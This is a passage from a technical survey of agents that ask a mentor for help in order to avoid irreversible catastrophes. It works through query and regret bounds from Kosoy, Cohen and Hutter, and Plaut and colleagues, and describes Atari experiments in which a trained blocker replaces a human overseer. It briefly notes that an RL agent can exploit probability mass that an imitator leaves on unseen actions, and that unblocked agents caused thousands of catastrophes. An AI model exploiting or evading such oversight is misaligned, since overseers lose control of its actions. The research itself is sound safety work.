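Noisy answers further increase the number of queries needed. A KWIK learner that sees only the tosses of a biased coin may need $\frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$ tosses to estimate the probability of heads, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerated error and $\delta$ the probability of exceeding it. That is 185 tosses for an error of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, although one answer would be enough if the overseer could state the probability. For $N$ candidate models that each predict probabilities, *Concentration and Confidence for Discrete Bayesian Sequence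 Predictors* (2013) gives a limit of order $\frac{N}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{N}{\delta}$. With 1,024 models and the same tolerances, this is about a million, ignoring constants.

### Delegating when an action might be a trap

KWIK learning says when a prediction is reliable, but it doesn't say how to earn reward in a world with traps. Kosoy's agent does both. It starts with $N$ equally likely hypotheses, each of which describes how the environment responds to actions and also how the mentor behaves. Kosoy calls a query a delegation, because the mentor doesn't just name an action but takes it on the agent's behalf. The algorithm divides time into intervals of fixed length and works as follows:

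1. At the start of an interval, the agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs and adopts a policy that would be optimal if that hypothesis were true.
2. Before each action, it looks for a remaining hypothesis under which the mentor would never take that action in that state. If it finds one, it delegates. Otherwise it acts.
3. It updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule, using the new state and, after a delegation, the mentor's choice.
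4. It discards every hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold $\eta$. If it discards the one it was following, it spends the rest of the interval on actions that all the remaining hypotheses allow, and delegates when there are none.

In the two-door example, the agent might draw the hypothesis that the packing area is on the left. The mentor would never go left under the other hypothesis, so the agent delegates. The mentor then goes right, which could not happen under the first hypothesis, so the agent learns the layout from one delegation.

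The algorithm treats any action the mentor might take as safe, so the mentor must never take an action that enters a trap and must, in every state, take some long-term optimal action with probability greater than $\epsilon$. Kosoy calls such a mentor $\epsilon$-sane. The mentor can otherwise be mediocre. If no action is dangerous, even a mentor who acts at random qualifies, and an agent that always delegated to them would have high regret. Kosoy measures regret against the optimal policy, so the agent has to learn to outperform its mentor.

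Each delegation is informative, which is why their number is limited. When the agent delegates in step 2, the hypothesis it is following has probability at least $\eta$, and under it the mentor takes the intended action with probability above $\epsilon$. Some other hypothesis, also with probability at least $\eta$, implies that the mentor never takes that action. Seeing what the mentor does therefore yields information of order at least $\eta\epsilon$. The agent's initial uncertainty is only $\ln N$, so the expected number of delegations, averaged over the hypotheses, is at most of order

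$$\frac{\ln N}{\eta\,\epsilon}$$

This looks as cheap as halving, but $\eta$ can't be a constant. The agent discards the true hypothesis with probability of up to about $\eta N$, so $\eta$ has to be well below $1/N$, which brings back at least one factor of $N$. A guarantee for every hypothesis, instead of an average over them, costs another factor of $N$. Kosoy sets $\eta$ to balance these dangers against regret, which makes it shrink as the horizon grows. The probability of more than $K$ delegations is then at most a constant times

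$$\frac{1}{K}\,N^{3/2}(\ln N)^{3/4}\left(\frac{1}{\epsilon}+A\right)^{3/4}\left(\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)^{1/4}$$

plus a term that does not depend on $K$. Here $A$ is the number of actions. The discount factor $\gamma$ is slightly below one and makes a reward $n$ steps ahead count for $\gamma^n$ of its value, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ serves as the agent's horizon.

For a robot with 16 hypotheses, four actions and a mentor who makes the best move at least 10% of the time, doubling the number of hypotheses to 32 raises the number of delegations the bound allows by a factor of about 3.3. Lowering the mentor's 10% to 1% instead raises it by a factor of about 4.5, and making the horizon 16 times as long doubles it. For the same proportional change, the number of hypotheses therefore affects the bound most and the horizon least.

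The term without $K$ is a bigger problem. It covers the cases in which the agent rules out the true hypothesis, and it also bounds the regret. Kosoy scales regret to lie between zero and one, so the bound is informative only if this term is below one. That requires a horizon of more than $N^6 \ln N\,(1/\epsilon + A)$ steps, multiplied by further factors for the unknown constant and for the loss from repairable errors. For the robot with 16 hypotheses, the product without these factors is about 650 million steps, or four years of nonstop work at five steps a second. The theorem shows that an agent can learn in a world with traps while delegating less and less often, but it doesn't give a practical bound for a real robot.

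### Assuming the worst about what has never happened

Assuming a finite list of equally likely hypotheses is a strong restriction. To cover an infinite list, a learner can give each hypothesis $i$ a weight $w_i$, with the weights adding up to one and simpler hypotheses usually getting more. When mistakes are harmless, the learner still makes few errors. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) extends the majority vote to weighted votes, and with two possible outcomes, the learner makes at most $\log_2(1/w)$ errors, where $w$ is the initial weight of the true hypothesis. If that weight is one in a million, the bound is 19 errors.

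When mistakes can be final, following a weighted majority of hypotheses isn't good enough, because the minority may be right that an action is disastrous. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, propose an agent that ranks its world models by current weight and keeps the top ones until they cover a fraction $\beta$ of its belief, say 95%. It then finds the policy with the highest worst-case reward across these models. To decide whether to query, it samples one world model and one mentor model from its beliefs and computes the reward the mentor would earn if both were accurate. It defers to the mentor if this reward exceeds its own worst-case reward by more than a random margin, or if its own worst-case reward is zero.

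The safety guarantee rests on a simple construction. For any event that has never happened, such as a fire in the warehouse, there is a model that matches the real world exactly until the first fire and then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before a fire can count against this model. If $\beta$ is high enough to include it, any plan that starts a fire has a worst-case reward of zero, so the agent picks another plan or defers. The probability that the agent is ever the first to cause the event is at most

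$$\frac{1-\beta}{c\,w}$$

where $w$ is the initial weight of the true model and $c$ is the weight of the fire model relative to it. If both are 0.001, the agent must consider models that cover 99.999999% of its belief to keep this probability below 1%.

Nobody has to define the event in advance or recognize that it is about to happen. An overseer who blocks dangerous actions has to see the danger in time, but this mentor only has to avoid it in their own behaviour. Cohen and Hutter regard this as an advantage because a person may be able to avoid a complicated failure without being able to recognize one in progress.

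Cohen and Hutter also proved that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that its probability of querying tends to zero. But they give no rate, so the result allows almost any number of queries. For example, a query probability of $1/\ln t$ at step $t$ tends to zero but produces about 79,000 queries in the first million steps.

Ebtekar and Cohen (2026) give a rate for a simpler agent in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*. Its real rewards lie between zero and one, but it starts out believing that a reward of $-L$ is also possible. Once it is used to good rewards, it has little to gain and much to lose by trying anything new. With $L = 100$, a 2% chance of permanently receiving $-100$ brings its expected reward per step below $-1$, the threshold at which a mentor takes over. To learn from its mentors, the agent also hands control to one at step $t$ with probability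 $t^{-1/3}$, for $\frac{\ln t}{6(1-\gamma)}$ steps each time. Ebtekar and Cohen proved that the agent falls noticeably short of its best mentor on at most about $T^{2/3}$ of the first $T$ steps.

The share of steps under the mentor's control tends to zero, but slowly. If $\gamma = 0.99$ (a horizon of 100 steps), then after a million steps each takeover lasts about 230 steps and the gaps between takeovers last about 100, so the mentor is still in control about 70% of the time. A robot that issues five commands a second would reach this point after 56 hours. After a billion steps, which would take the robot more than six years, the mentor's share would be about a quarter. These figures include only the random takeovers.

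### Querying with the leftover probability

An agent that only imitates its mentor needs hypotheses about the mentor, but not about how the world works. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and colleagues adapt pessimism to this case. Their imitator updates the weights of its mentor models after every query. It then ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined weight of that model and all those above it. It picks each action with the lowest probability that any kept model assigns to it. These probabilities usually add up to less than one, and the imitator queries the mentor with the remaining probability.

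Suppose two models remain. Under one, the mentor turns left with probability 0.7 and right with probability 0.3, and under the other both probabilities are 0.5. The minimum across the two models is 0.5 for left and 0.3 for right, so the imitator turns left 50% of the time, turns right 30% of the time and queries the mentor the remaining 20%. If one model had the mentor always turning left and the other always right, both minimums would be zero and the imitator would always query, whereas it would never query if the models agreed.

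The minimum protects against a weakness of ordinary Bayesian imitation, which averages over the models. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) explain in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that an averaging imitator in a new situation has to give some probability to actions the mentor would never take, especially those a short program can describe, because nothing it has seen rules them out. A reward-seeking agent kept close to such an imitator can exploit that probability. More demonstrations hardly help, because fairly simple unprecedented events keep occurring. Cohen and colleagues suggest the imitator that asks for help as a safer reference, but they could not test this because its exact form takes too much computation.

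Let $\theta_t$ be the probability that the imitator queries at step $t$, $A$ the number of actions and $w$ the initial weight of the mentor's true policy. The bound is

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\right] \le \frac{A}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w}+12\right)$$

If the sum of cubes is finite, the query probability tends to zero, but the total number of queries can still grow without limit. For example, if $\theta_t = 1/\sqrt{t}$, the cubes add up to about 2.6, while the expected number of queries after $T$ steps is about $2\sqrt{T}$. If the right-hand side is $S$, the expected number of queries in $T$ steps is at most $S^{1/3}T^{2/3}$. With $S = 1{,}000$ and a million steps, this bound is 100,000 queries.

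The fraction $\alpha$ also affects how safe the imitator is. The true policy stays among the leading models forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$, so $\alpha$ has to be much smaller than $w$. If $\alpha$ is reduced in proportion to $w$, the bound grows with the fourth power of $1/w$, and doubling the number of equally weighted models multiplies it by 16. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and don't know whether a better rate is possible. They point out that a period of pure demonstration can raise the weight of the true policy before the imitator starts acting. If half the models confidently predict the wrong action at some step, the weight of the true policy roughly doubles. In the worst case, though, each step contradicts just one model.

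Their simulation shows how far the bound can be from the actual number of queries. The mentor is a travel agency employee who recommends restaurants to three clients, each time choosing yes or no for four features, such as a Michelin star. For each client and feature, she says yes with a probability of one third, two thirds or one. This gives $3^{12} = 531{,}441$ possible mentors and 17 actions, counting the option of doing nothing. A client quits if the recommendations so far are over 100 times as likely under some other set of probabilities as under the client's own. With $\alpha = 10^{-14}$, the imitator made an average of 487 queries in 32,768 steps over 20 runs, and no client quit.

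That is 1.5% of all steps, but a client needs a recommendation on only about three eighths of them. On the other steps, every model predicts that the employee does nothing, so there is no reason to query. The employee made about 4% of the roughly 12,300 actual decisions. The imitator stays cautious for a long time. After 1,000 steps of one run, the leading models gave one of the recommendations for the second client probabilities between 0.11 and 0.44, so the imitator used the lowest, 0.11.

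If all the models start with equal weight, the right-hand side of the bound is

$$17 \times 10^{42} \times (24 \times 531{,}441 + 12) \approx 2.2 \times 10^{50}$$

But no cubed probability exceeds one, so their sum over 32,768 steps can't exceed 32,768 for any agent, even one that queries every time. The bound is therefore vacuous here. The extremely small $\alpha$ is only part of the reason, because the bound would still be about $3 \times 10^{25}$ with $\alpha$ as large as $w$, where the guarantee that the truth stays among the leading models disappears. The theorem proves that querying eventually fades, and the 487 queries are evidence about one small problem in which the answers happen to separate the models quickly.

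The other main result is about bad events, such as an imitator driving the robot into the shaft. As long as the true policy is among the leading models, the minimum for an action can't exceed the mentor's own probability of taking it. An action that the mentor would never take is then one that the imitator never takes. For events that are merely unlikely under the mentor, the protection is weaker, because at each step the imitator's own choice and the query both contribute to the probability of an action. If the mentor would cause an event within $t$ steps with a very small probability $p$, the corresponding bound for the imitator is roughly

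$$\frac{t^2 S}{(\ln 1/p)^3}$$

The bound approaches zero as $p$ does, but very slowly. Even with two equally likely models, two actions and a 1% chance of losing the true model, $S$ is about 960 million. Over 100 steps, the bound drops below one only if $p$ is smaller than about $10^{-9{,}200}$. The result also requires the environment to respond to an action in the same way regardless of who chose it.

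### When the truth is not on the list

All of these guarantees assume that the true rule, environment or mentor policy is among the hypotheses. If it isn't, the learner may stop asking while it is still wrong. Suppose the robot can lift up to 10.5 kg but considers only whole-number limits. It learns that a 10.2 kg bin is safe and an 11.5 kg bin is not, so 11 kg is the only limit left. It will then lift a 10.9 kg bin without asking and break its arm. Under the definition by Li and colleagues, the limit on queries should hold even if the truth is outside the class, but the answers then need not be accurate. *Agnostic KWIK learning and efficient approximate reinforcement learning* (2011) identifies this as a major limitation of the KWIK framework.

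The obvious remedy is to include more hypotheses, but this raises some query bounds far more than others. The following table shows how the bounds change when a class grows from 1,024 to 1,048,576 equally weighted hypotheses.

| Learner | What the bound limits | Effect of the larger class |
|---|---|---|
| Halving | Mistakes | From 10 to 20 |
| Simplest KWIK learner | Queries | From 1,023 to 1,048,575 |
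| Kosoy's agent | Delegations | About 55,000 times as many |
| Conservative imitator | Sum of cubed query probabilities | About $10^{12}$ times as large |

A designer who can tolerate mistakes can therefore add hypotheses almost freely, but one who can't has to choose between a short list that may omit the true hypothesis and a long one that may require more help than anyone can give. These are upper bounds, and only the KWIK figure comes with a proof that some classes need that many queries, so better algorithms could lower the last two.

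Cohen and Hutter suggest including every model that a computer could simulate, which makes it nearly harmless to assume that the true model is included. But then no computer can work out the agent's beliefs exactly. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) describes both problems as the difficulty with Bayesian methods, since the prior must contain the truth or something close to it, and the environment must allow the agent to compute or approximate its updated beliefs. Cohen and colleagues concede that assuming the true model is included is often unrealistic for their imitator, because no computational model matches a person exactly. They think a close approximation would plausibly be enough if it also gives the bad events a low probability, but they haven't proved it. Plaut and colleagues don't use a list of possible worlds, and assume instead that what the agent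 learns in one state carries over to similar states.

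## Query bounds for unfamiliar states when some mistakes are final

The warehouse robot never sees exactly the same scene twice. A bin has shifted a few centimetres, or a different person is standing in the aisle. If the mentor's answers applied only to the exact states the robot asked about, it would have to ask at every step. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell assume that an answer stays roughly valid in similar states. The agent can then reuse answers in those states, and it asks for help when no state it has asked about is similar enough to the current one.

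### Risks that add up

In their model, $\mu_t(s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ avoids catastrophe at step $t$, given that no catastrophe has happened before. The probability of getting through all $T$ steps is the product

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t(s_t,a_t)$$

The agent's regret is the mentor's product minus its own, both calculated on the states that the agent encounters.

An agent that takes a one-in-a-million risk at each of a million steps has only a 37% chance of avoiding catastrophe. Sublinear regret is therefore too weak a goal, because the average risk per step can fall while the total keeps growing. The total risk has to approach zero as the planned length of the run, $T$, grows. Risk accumulates during any one run, but the total can still be lower for a longer run because an agent that plans for one can be more careful from the first step.

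The agent never observes $\mu$, and all its feedback comes from the mentor's answers. For example, a robot that takes a blind corner at speed and hits nobody doesn't learn whether the risk was one in ten or one in a million.

### Local generalization

The model describes each state as a point in a space of $n$ dimensions, one for each feature, such as the weight of a bin or its distance from the shelf edge. Write $\pi^m(s)$ for the mentor's action in state $s$. Local generalization is the assumption that for some constant $L$ and any two states $s$ and $s'$,

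$$\left|\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s))-\mu_t(s,\pi^m(s'))\right|\le L\,\lVert s-s'\rVert$$

The left side compares two actions in the present state $s$, the one the mentor would take there and the one the mentor would take in $s'$. Suppose the mentor has lifted a 9.0 kg bin and the robot now faces a 9.2 kg bin. If $L$ is 0.01 per kilogram, copying the mentor's earlier decision to lift adds at most 0.2 percentage points of risk.

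In a medical example from Plaut and colleagues, a 3 mm spot on an X-ray probably carries about the same cancer risk as a 3.1 mm spot. If the risk did jump at exactly 3 mm, the assumption would fail for an encoding that treats size as a plain number, but a better encoding would place the two spots far apart. The agent doesn't need to know $L$ or the encoding, only the distance from the current state to the nearest relevant state for which it has an answer.

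The assumption always holds, with $2L$ in place of $L$, if the mentor picks the safest action in every state and the safety of each action changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance between states. Between the state where the mentor acted and the agent's current state, the borrowed action loses at most $L$ per unit of safety, and any other action gains at most $L$ per unit. Since the borrowed action was the safest in the mentor's state, it is at most $2L$ per unit less safe than the safest action in the current state.

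Some assumption of this kind is necessary. Suppose that every departure from the mentor's action is fatal, so that $\mu$ is one for that action and zero for all others. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that an agent that makes sublinearly many queries then can't guarantee that it will avoid every mistake, even when the class has finite VC dimension and the states are well spread.

### Why an unrestricted class defeats every algorithm

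Local generalization alone is not enough. If the mentor's policy can be any policy that satisfies it, the worst-case regret of every algorithm with sublinear queries tends to one. In some environments, the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid. This remains true even if the agent knows $L$ and all the states in advance, and if the states are spread evenly at random along a line.

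An example shows why. The line is a loading dock of length one, divided into $f$ equal sections, and the robot can steer left or right at each position. In every section, one direction is always safe. The other is safe at the edges of the section and gets riskier towards the middle, where the risk peaks at $L/2f$. Because both directions are safe at the edges, a separate coin toss can decide which direction is always safe in each section without violating local generalization. An answer in one section therefore gives no information about which direction is safe in any other.

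An agent that makes $q$ queries can ask in at most $q$ sections. In the rest it has to guess, and on average half its guesses are wrong. A wrong guess adds a risk of $L/4f$ on average, so the accumulated risk is about

$$\left(1-\frac{q}{f}\right)\frac{T}{2}\cdot\frac{L}{4f}$$

The proof depends on choosing the right number of sections. If there are as many sections as steps, each mistake carries so little risk that an agent that is always wrong still survives with a probability of at least $e^{-L/2}$, or 61% for $L=1$. The agent can ask about every section if there are no more sections than queries. The proof uses $f=\sqrt{qT}$ sections, a number between these extremes. The accumulated risk is then about $\frac{L}{8}\sqrt{T/q}$ when queries are rare, and it grows without limit if the ratio of queries to steps approaches zero.

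Take a million steps and $L=1$. An agent with 10,000 queries faces 100,000 sections, accumulates a risk of about 1.1 and survives with a probability of about $e^{-1.1}$, or a third. An agent with 100 queries faces 10,000 sections and survives about four times in a million. (These figures rest on average costs. The formal proof has looser constants because it also has to rule out lucky runs.)

The construction needs policies that switch direction more and more often as $T$ grows, so the class has infinite VC dimension. The positive result excludes such classes.

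### Asking when the nearest answer is too far away

Plaut, Zhu and Russell also gave an algorithm that succeeds when the class is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where mistakes do no lasting harm. Plaut and colleagues later generalized it into the second of their three reductions, which can start from any suitable learner for that setting. Here the learner is the one that queries at random with a budget of $k$. At each step:

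1. The learner proposes an action.
2. The agent looks through its stored answers for states in which the mentor took that same action, and measures the distance to the nearest one.
3. If the distance exceeds a radius $\varepsilon$, or there is no such state, the agent queries the mentor, takes the mentor's action and stores the state with the answer.
4. Otherwise the agent takes the proposed action. It may still make one of the learner's random queries.

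The search covers only answers with the same action. This matters because a mentor's decision to leave a bin on the shelf is no evidence that a robot can safely lift a similar, oddly shaped bin.

The safety argument multiplies two numbers. One is the expected number of steps at which the proposal differs from the mentor's action. For a class with Littlestone dimension $d$, this is at most $dT/k$. The other is the extra risk at each of those steps. Either the agent asks, which adds no risk, or it has a stored state within $\varepsilon$ in which the mentor took the proposed action, and local generalization limits the extra risk to $L\varepsilon$. The total is therefore at most

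$$L\varepsilon\cdot\frac{dT}{k}$$

Both the number of mistakes and the risk from each one must be bounded, because even a rare mistake can be fatal and small risks add up if the agent makes a mistake at every step. In one dimension, with a million steps, $d=10$ and $L=0.1$, the recommended settings are a radius of 0.001 and a budget of 31,600 random queries. The learner then makes at most 316 wrong proposals on average, and each adds at most 0.01% of risk, so the total is at most about 3.2%.

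The distance check adds queries of its own. At most $dT/k$ of them, on average, fall on steps where the proposal was wrong. At the others the proposal was right but the state was unfamiliar. Any two of these states that share a mentor action must be more than $\varepsilon$ apart, since otherwise the earlier answer would have made the later state familiar. Only a limited number of points fit into a space at that spacing. If $D$ is the largest distance between any two states the agent meets and there are $A$ actions, the number is of order

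$$A\left(\frac{D}{\varepsilon}\right)^n$$

Stricter safety can require many more queries because of this covering term. Halving the radius halves the risk per mistake but multiplies the covering term by $2^n$, which is 2 in one dimension and 1,024 in ten. The user can also halve the total risk by doubling the random budget $k$, which halves the number of mistakes. In many dimensions this takes far fewer extra queries, but $k$ can't exceed the number of steps. In ten dimensions the recommended $k$ for a million steps is already 534,000, so it can't be doubled.

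### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

So far the agent has only avoided catastrophe, and only on states that it shares with the mentor. But a robot is also supposed to deliver bins, and its own actions determine where it goes next. The third reduction shows that the same algorithm also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor in an environment that nobody resets.

The agent never sees $\mu$, so its behaviour can't depend on $\mu$, and the safety guarantee holds for every $\mu$ that satisfies local generalization. In the proof, Plaut and colleagues can therefore let $\mu$ stand for the probability that the next state lies in some chosen set, such as every place outside the shaft, instead of for safety. The guarantee then limits how much less likely the agent's actions are than the mentor's to lead into that set. Let $r$ be the bound on total extra risk. Adding up these limits over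 all steps and all choices of set shows that, at any step, the probability that the agent is in a given set of states differs from the mentor's by at most $r$.

Regret now has two parts. The agent may be in worse places than the mentor would have been, which adds at most $r$ per step when rewards lie between zero and one. It may also choose worse actions where it is, which adds at most $r$ over the whole run if rewards generalize locally too. The total is at most $(T+1)\,r$. With $r=3.2\%$ and a million steps, the agent falls at most about 32,000 points short of the mentor. In the warehouse with two doors, it ends up in the shaft at most 3.2 percentage points more often than the mentor. The total risk had to vanish because it is multiplied by $T$, since a robot that falls into the shaft early loses the reward of every later step.

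This part of the proof also requires local generalization for the environment's dynamics. An action copied from a nearby state must lead to nearly the same distribution of next states as the mentor's action in the current state.

With $\varepsilon=T^{-1/(n+1)}$ and $k=T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, the expected number of queries is at most of order

$$T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d+\frac{1}{\sigma}+\mathbb{E}[D^n]\right)$$

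Here $d$ is the VC dimension and $\sigma$ is the evenness of the states, as in the bound for random queries. If $d$ is the Littlestone dimension instead, the term $1/\sigma$ disappears. The regret bound has the same power of $T$ as the query bound, so both are sublinear. Plaut and colleagues know of no earlier guarantee of this kind for infinitely many states and irreversible errors.

How quickly the agent becomes self-sufficient depends mostly on $n$. The following table is for a million steps. The fourth column is the sum of the random queries, the wrong proposals and the covering term, using the constants from the proof. It is calculated for a class with Littlestone dimension 10, two actions and states at most one unit apart.

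| Dimension $n$ | Radius | Power of $T$ alone | Sum of the three terms | Steps until the power is 1% of $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 31,600 | 35,000 | $10^{8}$ |
| 2 | 0.01 | 100,000 | 160,000 | $10^{12}$ |
| 10 | 0.28 | 534,000 | 650 million | $10^{44}$ |

In one dimension the bound is usable, since it limits queries to 3.5% of all steps. In ten dimensions it allows 650 queries per step, so it places no real limit on them. The step counts in the last column are discouraging even in low dimensions, because at five steps a second the robot needs about 230 days to take $10^8$ steps and 6,300 years to take $10^{12}$. The spread of the states matters just as much, because doubling $D$ also multiplies the covering term by $2^n$.

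The original algorithm of Plaut, Zhu and Russell has a power of $(4n+1)/(4n+2)$, which gives 100,000 queries in one dimension and 720,000 in ten, though its bound on risk falls somewhat faster. The growth with dimension may not be due to irreversibility. Plaut and colleagues point out that Ortner and Ryabko's 2012 regret bound for infinitely many states has the same exponent as theirs, even though it assumes that every error is recoverable. They expect recorded demonstrations to help a great deal, because the agent would no longer have to cover the whole space with queries.

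### How much the assumptions carry

The algorithm has to measure distances perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. A uniform error is tolerable, since underestimating every distance by half only doubles the bound on risk. Occasionally mistaking an unfamiliar state for a familiar one is much worse. In the one-dimensional example, the learner makes up to 316 wrong proposals. If the detector passes 1% of them as familiar in states where the wrong action is fatal, the agent can expect about three catastrophes. The learner and the detector may well fail together, since learners often make mistakes in states that the detector has no data on either.

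Plaut notes in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* that researchers have widely studied how to detect unfamiliar inputs in image classification, but have studied it less for agents, where the stakes are highest. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, tested agents that ask for help when uncertain. Asking mostly prevented them from pursuing the wrong goal in new situations, but the methods still had substantial weaknesses.

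The theorem leaves the choice of encoding to the user. For local generalization to be plausible, the encoding has to include every feature that can make a safe action dangerous, such as whether a container holds water or acid. But each feature adds a dimension, and the query bound rises quickly with the number of dimensions. A compact encoding keeps the bound low but makes the assumption more likely to be false. The agent can run without knowing $L$, but nobody can say how safe a run of a given length will be without it.

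The learner also has to know the class that contains the mentor's policy. The algorithm for classes of finite VC dimension replaces the class with a finite approximation and keeps a weight for every policy in it. For VC dimension 2 and a million steps, the bound on the size of this approximation is $1.7\times10^{15}$ policies. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use. The version for finite VC dimension also requires environments that spread probability across states. A deterministic machine puts all the probability on a single next state, so $\sigma$ is tiny or zero, and the user has to rely on the version for finite Littlestone dimension instead.

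When the states lie on a line, the agent does not need the class. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* gives an algorithm that divides the line into intervals of length $1/g$, asks once in each interval it visits, and repeats the answer for later states there. After $T/g$ steps in one interval, it splits that interval in half and makes sure it has an answer in each half. If the mentor's policy consists of at most $K$ segments with one action each, the agent makes at most $(D+4)g$ queries, where $D$ is the largest distance between states, and adds a risk of at most $2LKT/g^2$. A load limit has two segments, so $K=2$. With a million steps, $L=0.1$, $D=1$ and $g=10{,}000$, the agent makes at most 50,000 queries and adds at most 0.4% risk. Doubling $g$ doubles the query bound and lowers the risk bound to 0.1%. These bounds hold even if the environment chooses the states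 adversarially. Real-valued load limits have infinite Littlestone dimension, so an agent cannot learn them against such an environment in the standard setting, but it can with a mentor and local generalization.

Finally, the guarantee is useful only if the mentor performs well. If the mentor has only a 37% chance of getting through the run, an agent with negligible regret has about the same chance. Plaut, Zhu and Russell think that high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid applications without one. Their mentor also follows one fixed policy without error. A single wrong answer would do lasting damage, because the agent stores it and treats it as support for the same action everywhere within $\varepsilon$ of the queried state.

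In *A Query Is Not a Commitment* (2026), the agent learns to correct experts' answers instead of simply obeying them, while also learning which answers are worth requesting. The regret bound covers both poorly chosen queries and the errors made while learning the corrections. It assumes that a fixed linear rule gives the best correction for each expert.

### Abstaining when nobody can answer

A mentor may be unavailable or too expensive. Liaw and Plaut argue in *Learning When Not to Learn* that giving every AI system a human supervisor may be impractical as the number of deployed systems grows. Their agent has no mentor, only a policy that already works on familiar inputs and the option of doing nothing.

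At each step the agent sees an input and either commits (follows the existing policy) or abstains and receives a reward of zero. Committing earns at most one point but can lose any amount. The origin of the input space represents the most familiar input, where committing is worthwhile, and the reward for committing changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. The agent learns only when it commits, because abstaining doesn't reveal the reward it would have received by committing.

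Liaw and Plaut prove that this agent has to be cautious, but that caution is not always enough. Suppose the reward for committing is $1-L\lVert x\rVert$ and the inputs $x$ are so heavy-tailed that their average distance from the origin is infinite. An agent that commits at the first step regardless of the input then has an infinite expected loss. Now suppose every input lies at distance $T$. Committing might earn one point each time or lose $LT-1$, and the agent can find out which only by trying. With $L=1$ and a million steps, the agent can lose 999,999 points by trying once, or forgo a million by never trying. No algorithm guarantees sublinear regret in this case.

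Their algorithm experiments only within a distance of $\ln T$ from the origin, which is 13.8 for a million steps. It divides this region into small cubes and commits in each one until the results show that committing there loses reward, with allowances for noise and for variation within the cube. After that, it abstains in that cube for good. Outside the region it always abstains. Its expected regret is at most of order

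$$(L+s^2)\,T^{\frac{n+1}{n+2}}(\ln T)^{n+1}+T\,p$$

where $s^2$ measures the noise in the rewards and $p$ is the probability that an input lies outside the region.

The regret is sublinear for any fixed distribution of inputs, but the logarithms make the bound large. For $n=1$ and a million steps, the first term is about 1.9 million even without its constants, while an agent that always abstains loses at most a million. The algorithm's guarantee is better than always abstaining only after about 25 million steps in one dimension and $10^{20}$ in two.

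The second term shows that an agent without a mentor still needs help. If the share of inputs beyond distance $r$ is $e^{-r/2}$, the agent skips about 1,000 of a million inputs because they are too unfamiliar. If the share is $1/r$, it skips about 72,000. In a warehouse, somebody has to move the bins that the robot skips, so abstentions may create human work that a count of queries leaves out. Models also differ in how they score abstentions. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) credits an agent that abstains with the value of a random guess plus a small bonus, which makes abstaining attractive wherever the agent can't beat chance by more than the bonus.

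Doing nothing must also be safe. A warehouse robot can usually stop safely, but a car in the fast lane of a motorway can't. Liaw and Plaut also concede that no error in their model is irreparable in every case. A commit inside the region can lose up to about $L\ln T$ points, and a long enough run makes up for any finite loss. But a robot at the bottom of the shaft can't earn anything back however long it waits. They leave such traps to future work.

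## Experiments that train a blocker to replace the human

The theorems about mentors assume that someone is always available when the agent needs help, but a real overseer can watch for only a limited time. In 2017, Saunders and colleagues therefore had a person supervise a learning agent for a few hours, then replaced the person with a blocker, a classifier trained on that person's decisions. Several later studies tried to fix the scheme's weaknesses, especially the amount of human time it needs and the catastrophes it fails to prevent.

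### Three games with invented catastrophes

The agents learned to play Atari video games. Mistakes in these games do no real harm, so Saunders and colleagues chose certain outcomes to count as catastrophes. In Pong, where each player moves a paddle up and down to return a ball, the agent's paddle must not come near the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders, the agent must not shoot the barriers that protect it. In Road Runner, the agent controls a bird fleeing a coyote and must not lose a life on the first level.

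Each experiment had three stages:

1. For about 4.5 hours, one of the researchers watched a new agent play a slowed-down game and blocked every catastrophic action. The agent received a penalty for each attempt.
2. The game paused while a neural network learned from the recorded frames which actions the person had blocked.
3. The network took over as the blocker, and the agent trained at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

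The blocker scores each proposed action between zero and one, and stops the action if the score exceeds a threshold. Because missing a catastrophe is much worse than stopping a harmless action, the threshold can start so low that the blocker stops many safe actions. The researchers then raise it until the agent can learn the game.

The blocker also needs a replacement for each action it blocks. In Pong it always moved the paddle up, and in Space Invaders it kept the agent's movement but cancelled the shot. In Road Runner it made the agent choose again. It never blocked the action with the lowest danger score, so the agent always had a move left.

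For comparison, other agents received penalties for catastrophes, but nothing stopped them from causing one after the human left. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty was larger than the most reward an agent could earn in an episode, so an agent could never gain by causing a catastrophe. In Space Invaders, the penalty could not be that large because the training method capped every reward and penalty at one point.

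Without oversight, agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. With a blocker, they caused none in Pong and Space Invaders and still learned to play well. In Road Runner, the blocker cut deaths from one in 200 frames to one in 10,000. Penalties alone also prevented most catastrophes, but the rate didn't appear to approach zero in any game. Agents with a blocker improved faster and scored higher than penalized ones, so blocking didn't seem to impair learning.

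The Pong blocker also stopped every catastrophe by agents it had not trained with. One of them used a different learning algorithm, and another had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone. A team that tests many agents on the same task may therefore need the hours of human supervision only once. However, a run without failures doesn't prove that a blocker is safe.

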